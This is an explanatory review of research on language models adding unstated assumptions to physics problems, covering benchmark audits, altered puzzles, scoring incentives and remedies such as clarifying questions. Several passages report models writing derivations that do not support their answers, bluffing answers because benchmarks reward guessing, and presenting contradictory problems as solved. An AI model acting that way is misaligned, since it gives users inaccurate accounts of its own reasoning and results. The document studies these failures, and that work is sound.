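All four schemes start from answers marked wrong, and many of those marks are mistaken. Ansari and colleagues had physicists review apparent errors on six benchmarks, matching each question to a reviewer with expertise in its subfield. The reviewers could attribute each apparent error to the benchmark (a faulty question or reference answer), the grader (a correct answer marked wrong) or the model. The benchmarks included UGPhysics, which contains undergraduate exercises, and PRISM-Physics, which contains more advanced ones.

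| Benchmark | Cases | Model error | Grader error | Benchmark error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics part | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | Not available | 30 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | Not available | 21 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| All six | 308 | 19 | 95 | 194 |

The reviewers blamed the model in only 19 of 308 cases, or 6 percent. Many of the grader errors are easy to confirm. For example, PHYBench's marking program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), even though it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. In another case, GPT-5.6-Sol gave a general formula for the force between the ends of a polymer, along with its limit for small extensions. The marker rejected the response even though the limit matched the reference answer.

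The 6 percent depends heavily on how Ansari and colleagues chose the cases. For the first four benchmarks, they reviewed only questions on which the original marking had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answer. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, they reviewed every question, including any the model had answered correctly. These two benchmarks contribute 58 of the 308 cases, and the model may not have lost marks on some of the 51 faulty questions among them. Ansari and colleagues also had no original marks for individual questions in these two sets, so they could not count grader errors there. The reviewers blamed the model for 12 of the 250 cases from the other four benchmarks, or 4.8 percent.

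Even that figure leaves out many mistakes that the model makes on some attempts but not others. On HLE and PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each question, and a question entered the audit only if all of them failed. After removing the faulty HLE questions, Ansari and colleagues had 116 left, and the audit had found a model error in 8 of them (7 percent). When they ran the model again on the same 116 questions, 21 percent of its individual attempts were wrong. Selection doesn't fully explain why the audit found so few model errors, because on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, where the model had only one attempt per question, the reviewers blamed it in just one of 96 cases.

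The reviewers often disagreed. Two reviewers independently labeled 196 of the 250 cases and agreed on 140 (71 percent). In 22 cases, one blamed the model and the other blamed the benchmark or the grader. A third review settled these disputes, but they outnumber the 12 cases finally attributed to the model. All the reviewers of these cases also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have made them agree more often.

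### A missing condition in the Kitaev model

Ansari and colleagues explicitly treat a missing assumption as the benchmark's fault if a solver needs it to reach the intended answer and cannot infer it unambiguously from the question. This rule doesn't cover ordinary licensed assumptions, since a solver can infer them from the kind of problem.

Challenge 44 in CritPt is an example of how the rule works. The task is to find the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet in which quantum spins sit on a honeycomb lattice and each interacts with its three neighbours. All three interactions have strength 1, and the answer is needed to three decimal places. The problem doesn't include the formula for the energy. Physicists use two conventions for that formula, one with Pauli matrices, whose measured values are +1 and −1, and one with spin operators, which are half as large.

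Each interaction multiplies two of these quantities, so switching from Pauli matrices to spin operators divides every energy by four. For example, an energy of −8 would become −2. The question also asks how many lowest-energy states there are, and that number stays the same because the order of the energies doesn't change. The reviewer fixed the question by writing out the formula with Pauli matrices.

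Before the repair, a model could do the physics correctly and still lose the mark because it had not guessed the question writer's convention. Someone classifying the wrong answer might even attribute it to an unstated assumption by the model, although the writer had made one too. The question about the lightly damped spring may have a similar fault.

A model can also lose marks for refusing to add an assumption. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to travel from its source to a detector and offers 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds as possible answers. It gives neither the distance nor the speed. An electron moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cover about 10 m, 2 m or 1 m in these times, so any of the three could be right. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the question did not give enough information to determine the answer. The original marking counted this as wrong because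 the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

Marking answers against a reference can miss an added assumption when the model and the question writer share it. In the CMT-Benchmark question about quantum spins in two magnetic fields, one statement is that the energy needed to excite the system vanishes at h = 1 when g is zero. For a one-dimensional chain, this is true if the formula counts each pair of neighbours once, but if it counts each pair twice, the energy vanishes at h = 2. The original question specified neither the dimension nor the way of counting, yet GPT-5.6-Sol accepted the statement, in agreement with the reference answer.

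These cases cast some doubt on the count in PHYSICS, which was not one of the six benchmarks in the audit. Zhao and colleagues did a final review of the problems that all five leading models had missed and removed 75, including 27 with wrong reference answers, 27 with ambiguous questions or answers, and 6 that turned on rounding or unstated approximations. But a faulty problem could escape this review if one of the models gave the expected answer. Some of the 19 non-existent assumptions may therefore be disagreements with the question writer about an approximation.

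The audit cannot show how often missing conditions cause wrong marks, because the benchmark errors it counts also include plain mistakes in reference answers. For example, the reference answer to one HLE question was −√2, but the correct answer had to be a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, which can never be negative. The CritPt results give a rough idea of how much wording matters. Marked against the reviewers' own solutions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 percent on 56 challenges as originally worded, and 87.5 percent after the reviewers repaired 19 of them and dropped two. Its official score on all 70 challenges was much lower, at 32.3 percent, and Ansari and colleagues attribute most of that difference to how the answers were evaluated rather than to flaws in the questions.

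The audit also doesn't put an upper limit on the number of assumptions that models add. It gives each case only one label, and when both the question and the answer are faulty, it labels the question as faulty. A model that chose spin operators in the Kitaev problem without saying so would therefore not count as having made an error, even though that choice changed its answer by a factor of four.

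### How to measure the rate

None of these five studies counts this error separately for a current frontier model. Ansari and colleagues describe some of GPT-5.6-Sol's persistent errors but don't count them by type, and CMPhysBench tested only models from 2025 or earlier. PHYSICS does give an upper limit for one recent model. GPT-6 Astra failed 8.9 percent of the 794 test problems in total, so added assumptions cannot have caused more failures than that. Their actual share of those failures is unknown, since a stronger model may make a different mix of mistakes from Qwen3.5-9B.

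Errors are harder to trace without access to a model's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues could look for the source of an error in Qwen3.5-9B's public reasoning traces. Wang, Huang and colleagues left xAI's Grok 4 out of their error analysis because it doesn't show its intermediate reasoning. For models like Grok 4, a better approach is to change the question and see whether the answer changes.

Researchers could write each question in two versions that differ in one condition. For the passing observer, the neutral version would give the speed as v, as the original does. The explicit version would add that v may be any speed below that of light. The correct answer is the same for both, so a model's results on the pair help to separate an added assumption from a lack of knowledge:

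| Neutral version | Explicit version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No harmful assumption |
| Wrong | Right | The model assumed a low speed in the neutral version |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model may not know the physics |
| Right | Wrong | Chance variation between attempts |

A model will sometimes get only the explicit version of a problem right by chance, so the best estimate subtracts the number of pairs in which it got only the neutral version right. If a model was tested on 800 pairs and got only the explicit version right in 30 and only the neutral version right in 10, the estimated rate would be 20 out of 800, or 2.5 percent. Running each version several times would make the estimate steadier.

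The extra sentence could also help a model by signaling that relativity matters. To check this, researchers could add a third version that mentions relativity without indicating how large v is. If the model does as well on this version as on the explicit one, the mention of relativity may explain the improvement. In a fourth version, they could specify that v is much smaller than the speed of light, which makes the classical formula acceptable. This would show whether a model adapts to the stated condition or has learned to give the relativistic formula every time.

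Before any model saw the questions, at least two physicists would have to solve every version without seeing a reference answer and write down the assumptions they thought the question justified. If they disagreed about the answer or the assumptions, the researchers would repair or drop the question. This would have caught the missing convention in the Kitaev question if the physicists had chosen different conventions or written down the one they used. Yang and Wang already pair impossible mechanics problems with matching solvable ones in a similar way, but they test whether models notice contradictions.

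The test would also need roughly 750 independent questions to measure a rate of about 2 percent to within one percentage point. Researchers could use fewer if they chose questions with a tempting assumption, such as a low speed or a small angle, but the result would apply only to questions of that kind.

People would still have to read the answers, because a pair can reveal only the assumption it was built to test. Several physicists should rate each answer without knowing which model wrote it or how the other raters or an AI reviewer rated it. They could judge separately whether the solution adds a condition, whether the text or a convention supports it, whether the solver disclosed it, and whether it changes the answer, instead of choosing one label from a list. They should also read a sample of the answers marked correct, because they would otherwise miss assumptions shared with the question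 writer, like the one about the spin chain.

Finally, the researchers should report how far the raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two raters each applied the label "added assumption" to a random 11 percent of answers. They would still agree on about 80 percent of all answers, mostly because both had left the label off. A common way to correct for this is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

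where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two raters agreed on 90 percent of answers, kappa would be only about 0.49.

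## Why models add assumptions

Three explanations could account for added assumptions. A model may solve a more familiar problem instead of the one given. It may guess what the person who set the question intended. Or its training may have rewarded it for answering even when information is missing. More than one explanation can apply to the same answer, but they predict different behaviour, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

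### A familiar problem displaces the one asked

This explanation assumes that language models retain many standard problems and their solutions, and that a new problem resembling one of them can call up the old solution along with the conditions it depends on. If so, models should do worse on an altered version of a well-known problem than on the original, even when the altered version is easier. Their wrong answers should also tend to be correct for the original.

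The closest evidence from physics comes from QFT-Bench, a set of 75 graduate-level and research-level problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on these problems and had Anthropic's Opus 5 sort the wrong answers into four categories. One is the "strong-prior" error, in which the model relies on a familiar textbook result over the information in the problem or its own derivation. For this category, Opus 5 had to check whether the model would have been right if it had kept to that information or derivation.

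One problem asks for a Noether charge, the conserved quantity that belongs to a symmetry. Its size depends on the scale of the transformation that expresses the symmetry, so doubling the transformation doubles the charge. The problem fixes this scale with a factor of 1/e, where e is the strength of the interaction. It also defines two integrals, one over the electric field and one over the magnetic field. If we call them Q_E and Q_B, the correct charge is

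Q_E/e + θeQ_B/(8π²)

where θ is another constant of the theory. Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, derived exactly this. It then multiplied the result by e to give the electric term its conventional form, and answered

Q_E + θe²Q_B/(8π²)

If e is 0.3, this is 30 percent of the correct charge. Kimi-K3 replaced the quantity that the problem had defined with the one physicists more often use, but it did not assume anything new about the physical situation. Using a familiar result could add a physical condition in the same way. For example, using the classical Doppler formula adds the assumption that the speed is low.

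Liu and colleagues report the categories for two groups of models, not for each model separately:

| Category | Share of errors, stronger half of models | Share of errors, other models |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| Strong-prior | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Instruction following | 31.5% | 20.8% |

Stronger models make strong-prior errors less often than weaker models do. According to the published accuracies, the 20 strongest models gave about 75 wrong answers out of 1,500, and the other 19 gave about 464 out of 1,425. Strong-prior errors therefore make up roughly 1 percent of all answers in the stronger group and 4 percent in the weaker one. They are a larger share of the stronger group's errors because conceptual mistakes fall even faster as models improve.

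The strong-prior category also overlaps only partly with added assumptions. Opus 5 was told to classify "an approximation that was not requested" under instruction following and to give that category priority, so it would probably have put the low-speed answer to the passing-observer problem there. Three experts checked 60 sampled responses and confirmed 98 percent of Opus 5's verdicts on correctness, but Liu and colleagues report no such check of the error categories.

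### Altered puzzles

Puzzles offer a more direct test, because researchers can change one detail of a puzzle that every model has probably seen. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles. The leading models solved nearly all the originals, but the best, OpenAI's o3, solved only 59.7 percent of the altered versions. GPT-4o solved 29.5 percent.

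In one of the puzzles, a dog crosses a river without using a bridge or getting wet. The familiar answer is that the river is frozen. In the altered version, the day is hot and it is raining hard, so the intended answer is that the dog has no fur to get wet. A solver who still answers that the river is frozen has added a condition that the text rules out. In a step-by-step analysis of five small open models, unsupported assumptions made up 21 to 23 percent of the faulty premises. However, GPT-4o classified the premises, and it matched human raters only 71 percent of the time.

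A newer test links the error more closely to memory. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so the riddle no longer needs a trick to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9 percent on the original riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered versions. By contrast, 100 human participants scored 50.5 percent on the originals and 80.5 percent on the altered versions.

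Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40 percent of every riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the less often it solved the altered version. A reaction to the riddle's style alone would hardly explain this, since the altered versions all share that style. But none of the nine models used a thinking mode, which produces a long reasoning trace, so the scores may not carry over to models that do.

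Thinking at length doesn't necessarily help. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, collected 164 altered mathematics problems and puzzles and compared models that produce long reasoning traces with similar models that don't. In a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, the first pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model assumed the pair was only temporarily infertile and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated this as a typo.

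To distinguish disregarding a puzzle's conditions from misreading them, Jang and colleagues scored only replies whose opening paragraphs showed that the model had understood the conditions. On the altered puzzles, Qwen3-235B scored 74 percent with thinking off and 38 percent with it on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80 to 66 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. But the selection of replies affects the comparison. When all replies are counted, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scores 38 percent and its base model scores 30 percent.

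In a further experiment, they cut Qwen3-32B's thinking short. Its score rose from 33 to 54 percent on altered competition problems but fell from 75 to 31 percent on the originals. This fits the idea that longer thinking gives a model more chances to revert to a familiar solution. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found the opposite pattern with altered puzzles, where o3, which reasons at length, solved twice as many as GPT-4o. But those two models differ in much more than the length of their reasoning.

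Other results also suggest that wording can trigger a stored solution. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), when models were trained on the outputs of stronger ones, their choice of strategy depended more on irrelevant words in a question than on its structure. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), several models gave the well-known answer to the Monty Hall game-show problem, "switch", for a version in which the contestant should stay with the first door.

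However, material in a prompt can lead a model away from a familiar solution that would have been correct. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports that models relied less on scientific laws they knew when the prompt included examples. In the economics tasks, the share of replies based on a known law fell from 100 to 80 percent when the prompt contained ten examples, and accuracy dropped by 15.7 percentage points.

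A deeper objection is that almost any wrong answer resembles the right answer to some other problem, so someone who looks for the familiar problem only after seeing the mistake will usually find one. Researchers can test the explanation only if they measure familiarity separately, as Fascendini and colleagues did. Zhao and colleagues took the problems in PHYSICS from public sources but have not measured how many of them appear in the models' training data, so nobody knows how familiar the passing-observer problem was to Qwen3.5-9B.

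### A guess at what the setter expects

A model may also interpret a problem correctly but answer a different one because it infers that the setter meant to ask that instead. This explanation holds only if exam questions often omit conditions, the model has learned which conditions usually go with which kinds of question, and its answer depends on the reference answer it predicts. If the explanation is right, the added assumption should change with clues about the question's source, and the model should drop it when the text rules it out.

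There is good evidence that questions omit conditions. Liu and colleagues adapted problems from course materials and found that the originals often left out necessary assumptions, left conventions implicit or did not specify the quantity to calculate. The surrounding chapter had provided that context. The physicists who audited six benchmarks also had to supply missing conventions, such as the choice between Pauli matrices and spin operators in the Kitaev model.

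A guess of this kind can be rational for a solver who wants marks. Suppose that a model puts the chance that the setter of the passing-observer problem wants the classical formula at 60 percent, and the chance that the setter wants the relativistic one at 40 percent. These figures are invented, but the marking rules are those of PHYSICS, which give hedged answers no credit:

| Answer | Average score |
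|---|---|
| Classical formula | 0.6 |
| Relativistic formula | 0.4 |
| Both formulas, without choosing | 0 |

The classical formula gets the best score even though the question does not justify it. But assuming a low speed only helps if the assumption is likely to be right, and the question writers in PHYSICS seem to state a low speed when they want the solver to use one.

Qwen3.5-9B's remark about the "likely context (Chapter 3)" is the most direct evidence for this explanation, because the model's stated reason for choosing the classical formula was a guess about the source. But one remark from one small model is very little evidence, and it can be interpreted in other ways.

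The main problem with this explanation is that models also override explicit conditions, which a solver trying to meet the setter's expectations would have no reason to do. The instructions for the lattice problem ruled out adding symmetries, but Gemini 2.5 Pro added one. The problem given to Kimi-K3 fixed the scale of the charge, and Liu and colleagues had reviewed their questions to remove this kind of ambiguity.

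Some of the failures may occur because the model treats the question as containing a mistake. Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models often raise the possibility of a typing error or mistranslation. To prevent this, they added reminders that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model had to follow the conditions as written. With three versions of the reminder, Qwen3-32B's score on the altered competition problems rose from 33 percent to between 38 and 45 percent, so most of the failures remained.

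### What a reasoning trace can show

The second explanation relies on reasoning traces more than the others do, because a model's guess about the problem setter leaves few other signs. But a trace can fail to support the answer that follows it, and even one that supports the answer may not describe what caused the model to give it.

Liu and colleagues measured only the first kind of failure. They had Opus 5 check whether each correct answer followed from the derivation before it. On average across the 39 models, 7.2 percent of the correct answers did not follow. The rate was roughly 20 to 40 percent for the Llama models, which are older, and close to zero for several of the strongest models.

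Llama-4-Maverick had to calculate the determinant of a two-by-two matrix. It worked out one entry as 28h² + 8h, then wrote 8h² + 4h in the matrix without explaining the change. The second expression and the final answer were both correct. If h and the problem's other variable, c, are both 1, the correct determinant is 18, but the derived entry gives 126. In another example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an expression that simplifies to the constant 2, mentioned "careful sign tracking", and then gave the correct formula, −12λ² + 12λ − 2. The most likely explanation is that both models recalled the results and wrote derivations to fit them.

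The 7.2 percent figure is uncertain because Opus 5 agreed with the human experts only 73 percent of the time on whether a derivation supported its answer. The figure also covers only correct answers, although added assumptions matter most when the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the derivation of a wrong answer supports that answer.

In an example from *ReverseMath* (2026), a model added a condition that cannot have produced its answer. The test consists of mathematics problems rewritten to ask for a different quantity. One original problem has the answer 20, and its rewritten version has the answer −1. A model calculated 100 − 101 = −1, wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative, and then wrote 100 − |−1| = 20. Requiring a positive answer doesn't explain the 20, because 100 − |−1| is 99. Since 20 is the answer to the original problem, the model seems to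 have added the condition to get back to an answer it had memorized.

A model may also follow a stated answer and make little use of the steps before it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a small model answered 82 percent of 150 common-sense questions correctly when given ordinary written reasoning, and 10 percent when the text contained a conflicting answer. In a related test, spoiling the last step, which stated the answer, made accuracy collapse, but spoiling the step before it left accuracy at 83 percent. The models had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and frontier models may behave differently.

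The remark about Chapter 3 has at least three possible explanations. Qwen3.5-9B may have guessed what a setter would expect at that point in a course, which would support the idea that the assumption came from a guess about the setter. It may have seen the problem in the third chapter of a book during training and recalled the chapter along with the solution, which would support the idea that a familiar problem displaced the one it was given. Or it may have been going to use the classical formula anyway and written the remark to justify it, which would not show why it added the assumption.

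### A reward for answering

Training and testing may also teach a model that any answer is better than none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. The paper compares models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance whenever its guess has any chance of being right. In the puzzle about a train that covers 100 miles at an unstated speed, a model that answers "two hours" assumes 50 mph. If there is a 5 percent chance that the setter had that speed in mind, the answer scores 0.05 points on average, while pointing out the missing speed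 scores zero.

The result changes when a wrong answer costs k points. The average score for guessing is then

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, the guess about the train earns 0.05 − 0.95, or −0.90, and the model does better to say that the speed is missing. To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t):

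| Confidence needed to answer | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a 75 percent confidence threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but an admission could still score lower than a fair answer containing a false statement. Physics benchmarks have similar rules. PHYSICS requires each model to state its confidence in its answers, but Zhao and colleagues do not use that number in the accuracy scores. QFT-Bench counts a response as wrong if it has no boxed final answer, and Sonnet 5 lost a point this way despite finding the right values.

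A scoring rule can change a model's behaviour only if developers train models on it or choose between models by their scores. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of training. In reinforcement finetuning, a model attempts many problems, and an algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded replies more likely. Shi and colleagues trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems and rewarded only correct final answers. They then gave the models unanswerable questions and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. On 246 unanswerable mathematics problems, the trained models gave that reply at most 2 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues report that the training could reduce such replies by more than 80 percent.

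One of Shi and colleagues' examples shows an added assumption of the kind that PHYSICS describes. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. In the original problem the numbers start at 1, and the answer is 7, erased from the numbers 1 to 69. Their version leaves out the starting number. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers at first, worked out that they ran from 27 to 44, and answered 37. The altered problem has no single answer, because both solutions give the required average.

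The answer of 37 also counts against the first explanation. A model that had solved the familiar problem instead would have restored the missing condition and answered 7. This model apparently took the count of 18 from the fraction, since an average in seventeenths suggests that 17 numbers were left.

The reward also affected whether models answered when Shi and colleagues changed the training data. They replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Three of the four models then gave this reply to 73 to 90 percent of the unanswerable mathematics problems. The fourth, a small model specialised in mathematics, did so for only 1 percent.

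*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the scoring argument to reward models, programs that score replies during training and may favour long, confident ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other accounts of hallucination. One is a proof that no language model can be right on every possible input, which is too general to explain why a model left out a particular factor. The other is that human raters prefer replies that agree with them. This could help explain why models repair a contradictory problem and report it as solved, since rejecting it means telling users they are wrong.

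The biggest weakness of the scoring explanation is that it predicts that a model will answer, but not which answer it will give. The passing-observer problem contained all the information Qwen3.5-9B needed to give an answer that was right at every speed, and a reward for answering doesn't explain why it gave the narrower formula. The scoring explanation also cannot explain why Kimi-K3 derived the correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their definition of an error. It excludes replies that are wrong only because of context missing from the question, such as a reply about mobile phones to a user who asked about phones but meant landlines.

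Some recent models have also gone against the incentive. GPT-5.6-Sol pointed out that the question about the electron's travel time lacked data, and lost the mark. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 30 impossible mechanics problems. Their developers may have rewarded such replies in training, which would fit the explanation, but outsiders don't know what rewards these companies use.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

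The explanations are easiest to combine when a problem lacks information. The reward for answering makes a model choose something, and a familiar problem or a guess about the setter determines what it chooses. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. They could start from paired questions, like the neutral and explicit versions of the passing-observer problem, and then make these changes:

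| Change to the test | If a familiar problem takes over | If the model guesses the setter's wishes | If the reward for answering matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the same physics in an unfamiliar setting | Fewer added assumptions | Little change | Little change |
| Name a source, such as an introductory optics course or a relativity exam | Little change | The assumption follows the source | Little change |
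| Train copies of one model with different rewards for saying that data are missing | Little change on complete problems | Little change on complete problems | Fewer invented data on incomplete problems |

The first change needs care because an unfamiliar setting can make a problem harder in other ways. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real people, places and numbers in documents with fictitious ones. All nine models reasoned worse when this changed the answers, and three did so even when the answers stayed the same. A physics test would therefore have to count added assumptions as well as wrong answers. It would also have to measure how well each model could recite the original problem, since the first explanation predicts the largest effect for the problems a model knows best.

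Naming a source could also lead a model to recall a particular textbook problem. A better clue would describe the setter's habits without naming a subject, for example by stating that the setter mentions every approximation. If the model then stopped assuming a low speed, it had probably been guessing what the setter wanted, because the rest of the question would be unchanged and just as likely to make it recall the familiar problem.

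For the third change, training the same model in two ways, as Shi and colleagues did, is more informative than announcing a penalty in the prompt. Announcing a penalty would show whether a model can respond to a scoring rule, but not whether its past training caused the assumption. Researchers could compare the two versions without knowing how the leading companies train their models. They would have to test complete and incomplete problems separately, because the scoring argument applies mainly to the incomplete ones.

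Researchers could also edit the trace to test whether the remark about Chapter 3 affects the model's choice of formula. With an open model such as Qwen3.5-9B, they could stop the trace just before the remark and have the model continue from there many times. They would insert the original remark in some runs, a remark that the problem comes from a chapter on relativity in others, and nothing in the rest. If the model chose the classical formula equally often in all three conditions, the remark did not cause the choice. If the choice followed the inserted chapter, the model was using the supposed source to decide what to answer. This would still not show whether the idea of Chapter 3 first came from a guess or from memory.

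## What has been tried to keep models to the stated conditions

Some remedies change what a model reads before it answers, others change its training, and others check the finished answer. Most tests of these remedies measure overall accuracy or a related skill, such as noticing missing data, and very few directly count the assumptions a model adds.

### Prompts and second passes

One simple remedy is to state the problem more fully. *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (2026) reports how a reasoning model handled differently worded prompts for a problem about a rotating bowl. It concludes that an underspecified prompt made missing assumptions and oversimplified physics more likely. The solution to that prompt neglected parts of the bowl's rotational energy and angular momentum. However, the solution to a multimodal prompt got the same score for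 its physics approach, so the comparison is weak evidence that fuller prompts help. Users also can't rule out an assumption in advance if they don't expect the model to make it.

Zhao and colleagues tested two other remedies in the 2025 version of PHYSICS. They gave models their own first answers back and told them to "identify any mistakes" and revise. They also tried web retrieval, with the model writing up to three search queries about the key concepts and formulas. Both methods raised overall accuracy, but Zhao and colleagues didn't break down the gains by type of error, so it's unclear whether the models added fewer assumptions.

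Either method seems unlikely to do much about this error. Rechecking correct algebra doesn't expose an added assumption, and the prompt for the recheck doesn't mention assumptions. A web search about the Doppler effect could turn up the missing factor γ, but it could also turn up the classical formula without the conditions under which it holds. The retrieval prompt includes an instruction not to search for the entire question, so the results are less likely to fit the question's conditions.

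Prompts that mention the conditions have affected related errors. Jang and colleagues' reminders helped one model a little with altered problems, and Yang and Wang's "flawed" option led models to reject more impossible problems. But these tests used altered or contradictory conditions, so they don't show whether a similar prompt would have stopped Qwen3.5-9B from assuming a low speed.

A more direct prompt would tell the model to list the stated conditions and anything it adds. Research on students suggests that the timing of such a request matters. *Analyzing students' assumptions to varying degree of prompting during problem solving* (Sirnoorkar and Laverty, 2023) compared physics students who were asked for their assumptions at the start of a problem, at the end, or not at all. Its preliminary finding is that students seldom stated assumptions unless asked. Those asked at the start treated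 the request as separate from solving the problem. Those asked at the end to judge their solutions in light of their assumptions named assumptions closely tied to the solution and explained what would follow if those assumptions failed.

A model could begin with "no air resistance, constant g" and later use a formula that also requires equal launch and landing heights. Once the solution is written, the user can then ask when that formula would be wrong. The reply might not reveal why the model made the assumption, but a reader can still test whether the answer depends on that assumption.

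*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) combines a list made at the start with later checks. The system uses several language models to do calculations in theoretical physics. Before deriving anything, the main model must record its interpretation of the problem, its conventions and where the result should hold. It then adds each step to the same record, with references to the earlier entries the step relies on.

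A separate model reviews the steps that the main model identifies as pivotal. It receives only the step and the entries cited for it, and tries to derive the step independently or test it on special cases. Before the system releases an answer, another review checks the whole record for assumptions that the main model made but did not record.

For the passing observer, the record might contain the condition "v is less than c" and a step that gives the measured frequency as f(1 − v_r/c). A reviewer who tested this step at 0.6c would find that it doesn't follow from the condition, because the formula gives f at closest approach and the true frequency there is 1.25f. The main model would then have to correct the formula or record that it had assumed a low speed, and a person could reject that assumption.

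Morgensztern and colleagues say that their system is better than ordinary chat interfaces at finding errors and inconsistencies in prompts. That judgement comes from their own work on string theory and doesn't separate added assumptions from other problems. They also acknowledge that the system may not detect that it has made a choice. The reviewing model may miss the choice too if it tends to make the same assumption.

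### Asking for missing information

When a problem lacks data, a model can ask for it instead of making it up. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested this with problems that lack a single value. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the solver has to find out how many she had at first. The model picks its question from a list.

OpenAI's o1-preview picked a correct question to ask for 91 percent of school-level word problems and 98 percent of problems written as equations, but for only 50 percent of logic puzzles and 42 percent of planning problems. An inability to solve the puzzles doesn't explain the low logic score, because a model's accuracy at choosing a question hardly changed when Li and colleagues kept only the puzzles it could solve with complete information.

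Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* covers newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on problems that lack up to four values. The newer models solve nearly all of the original school-level problems, but do worse as more information is missing. In logic problems that lack two values, they underestimate the number of missing values about four times as often as they overestimate it. They also tend to stop asking too early, although they can solve the logic problems once they have every value.

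A correct final answer doesn't prove that a model asked for the information it needed. On an older medical test, a model with 30 billion parameters got 60 to 70 percent of cases right from the incomplete information alone. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* therefore tests each problem with several hidden answers. A physics version could leave out the launch angle of a thrown stone and use hidden angles of 20, 45 and 70 degrees. A model that always assumed 45 degrees would be right for only one of the three angles.

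In *SCICONVBENCH*, Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to physics. They took well-posed tasks in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and differential equations, and made 1,142 test cases by removing information or adding contradictions. The tested model could ask one question at a time, for up to 11 turns, and another language model answered from the complete task. The tested model then had to write a full specification of the task without solving it.

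One example is a problem about flow around a cylinder that doesn't give the Reynolds number, a measure of the fluid's inertia relative to its viscosity. If water flows past a cylinder 1 cm wide at 1 mm/s, the Reynolds number is about 10 and the wake is steady. At 10 cm/s, it is about 1,000 and the cylinder sheds vortices. A model that picks a value without asking the user may therefore simulate the wrong kind of flow.

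GPT-5.2 did best on problems with missing information, but it correctly filled every gap by asking in only 52.7 percent of cases. The abstract mistakenly gives this figure as the result for fluid mechanics, where no model reached 30 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on problems with contradictions, scoring 82.7 percent to GPT-5.2's 56.0 percent. A model that is good at asking for missing data is therefore not necessarily good at questioning contradictory data.

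Somasekharan and colleagues also counted cases in which the final specification was right but the model had not cleared up every problem with the user. This happened in an average of 8.2 percent of cases with missing information and 14.7 percent of those with contradictions. These figures understate how often models make silent assumptions, because they include only guesses that matched the hidden task. Silently choosing the wrong flow speed, for example, would count as a failure instead. Models did worst on numerical settings and choices of solver, and also did poorly on the choice of physical regime, such as whether a speed is low.

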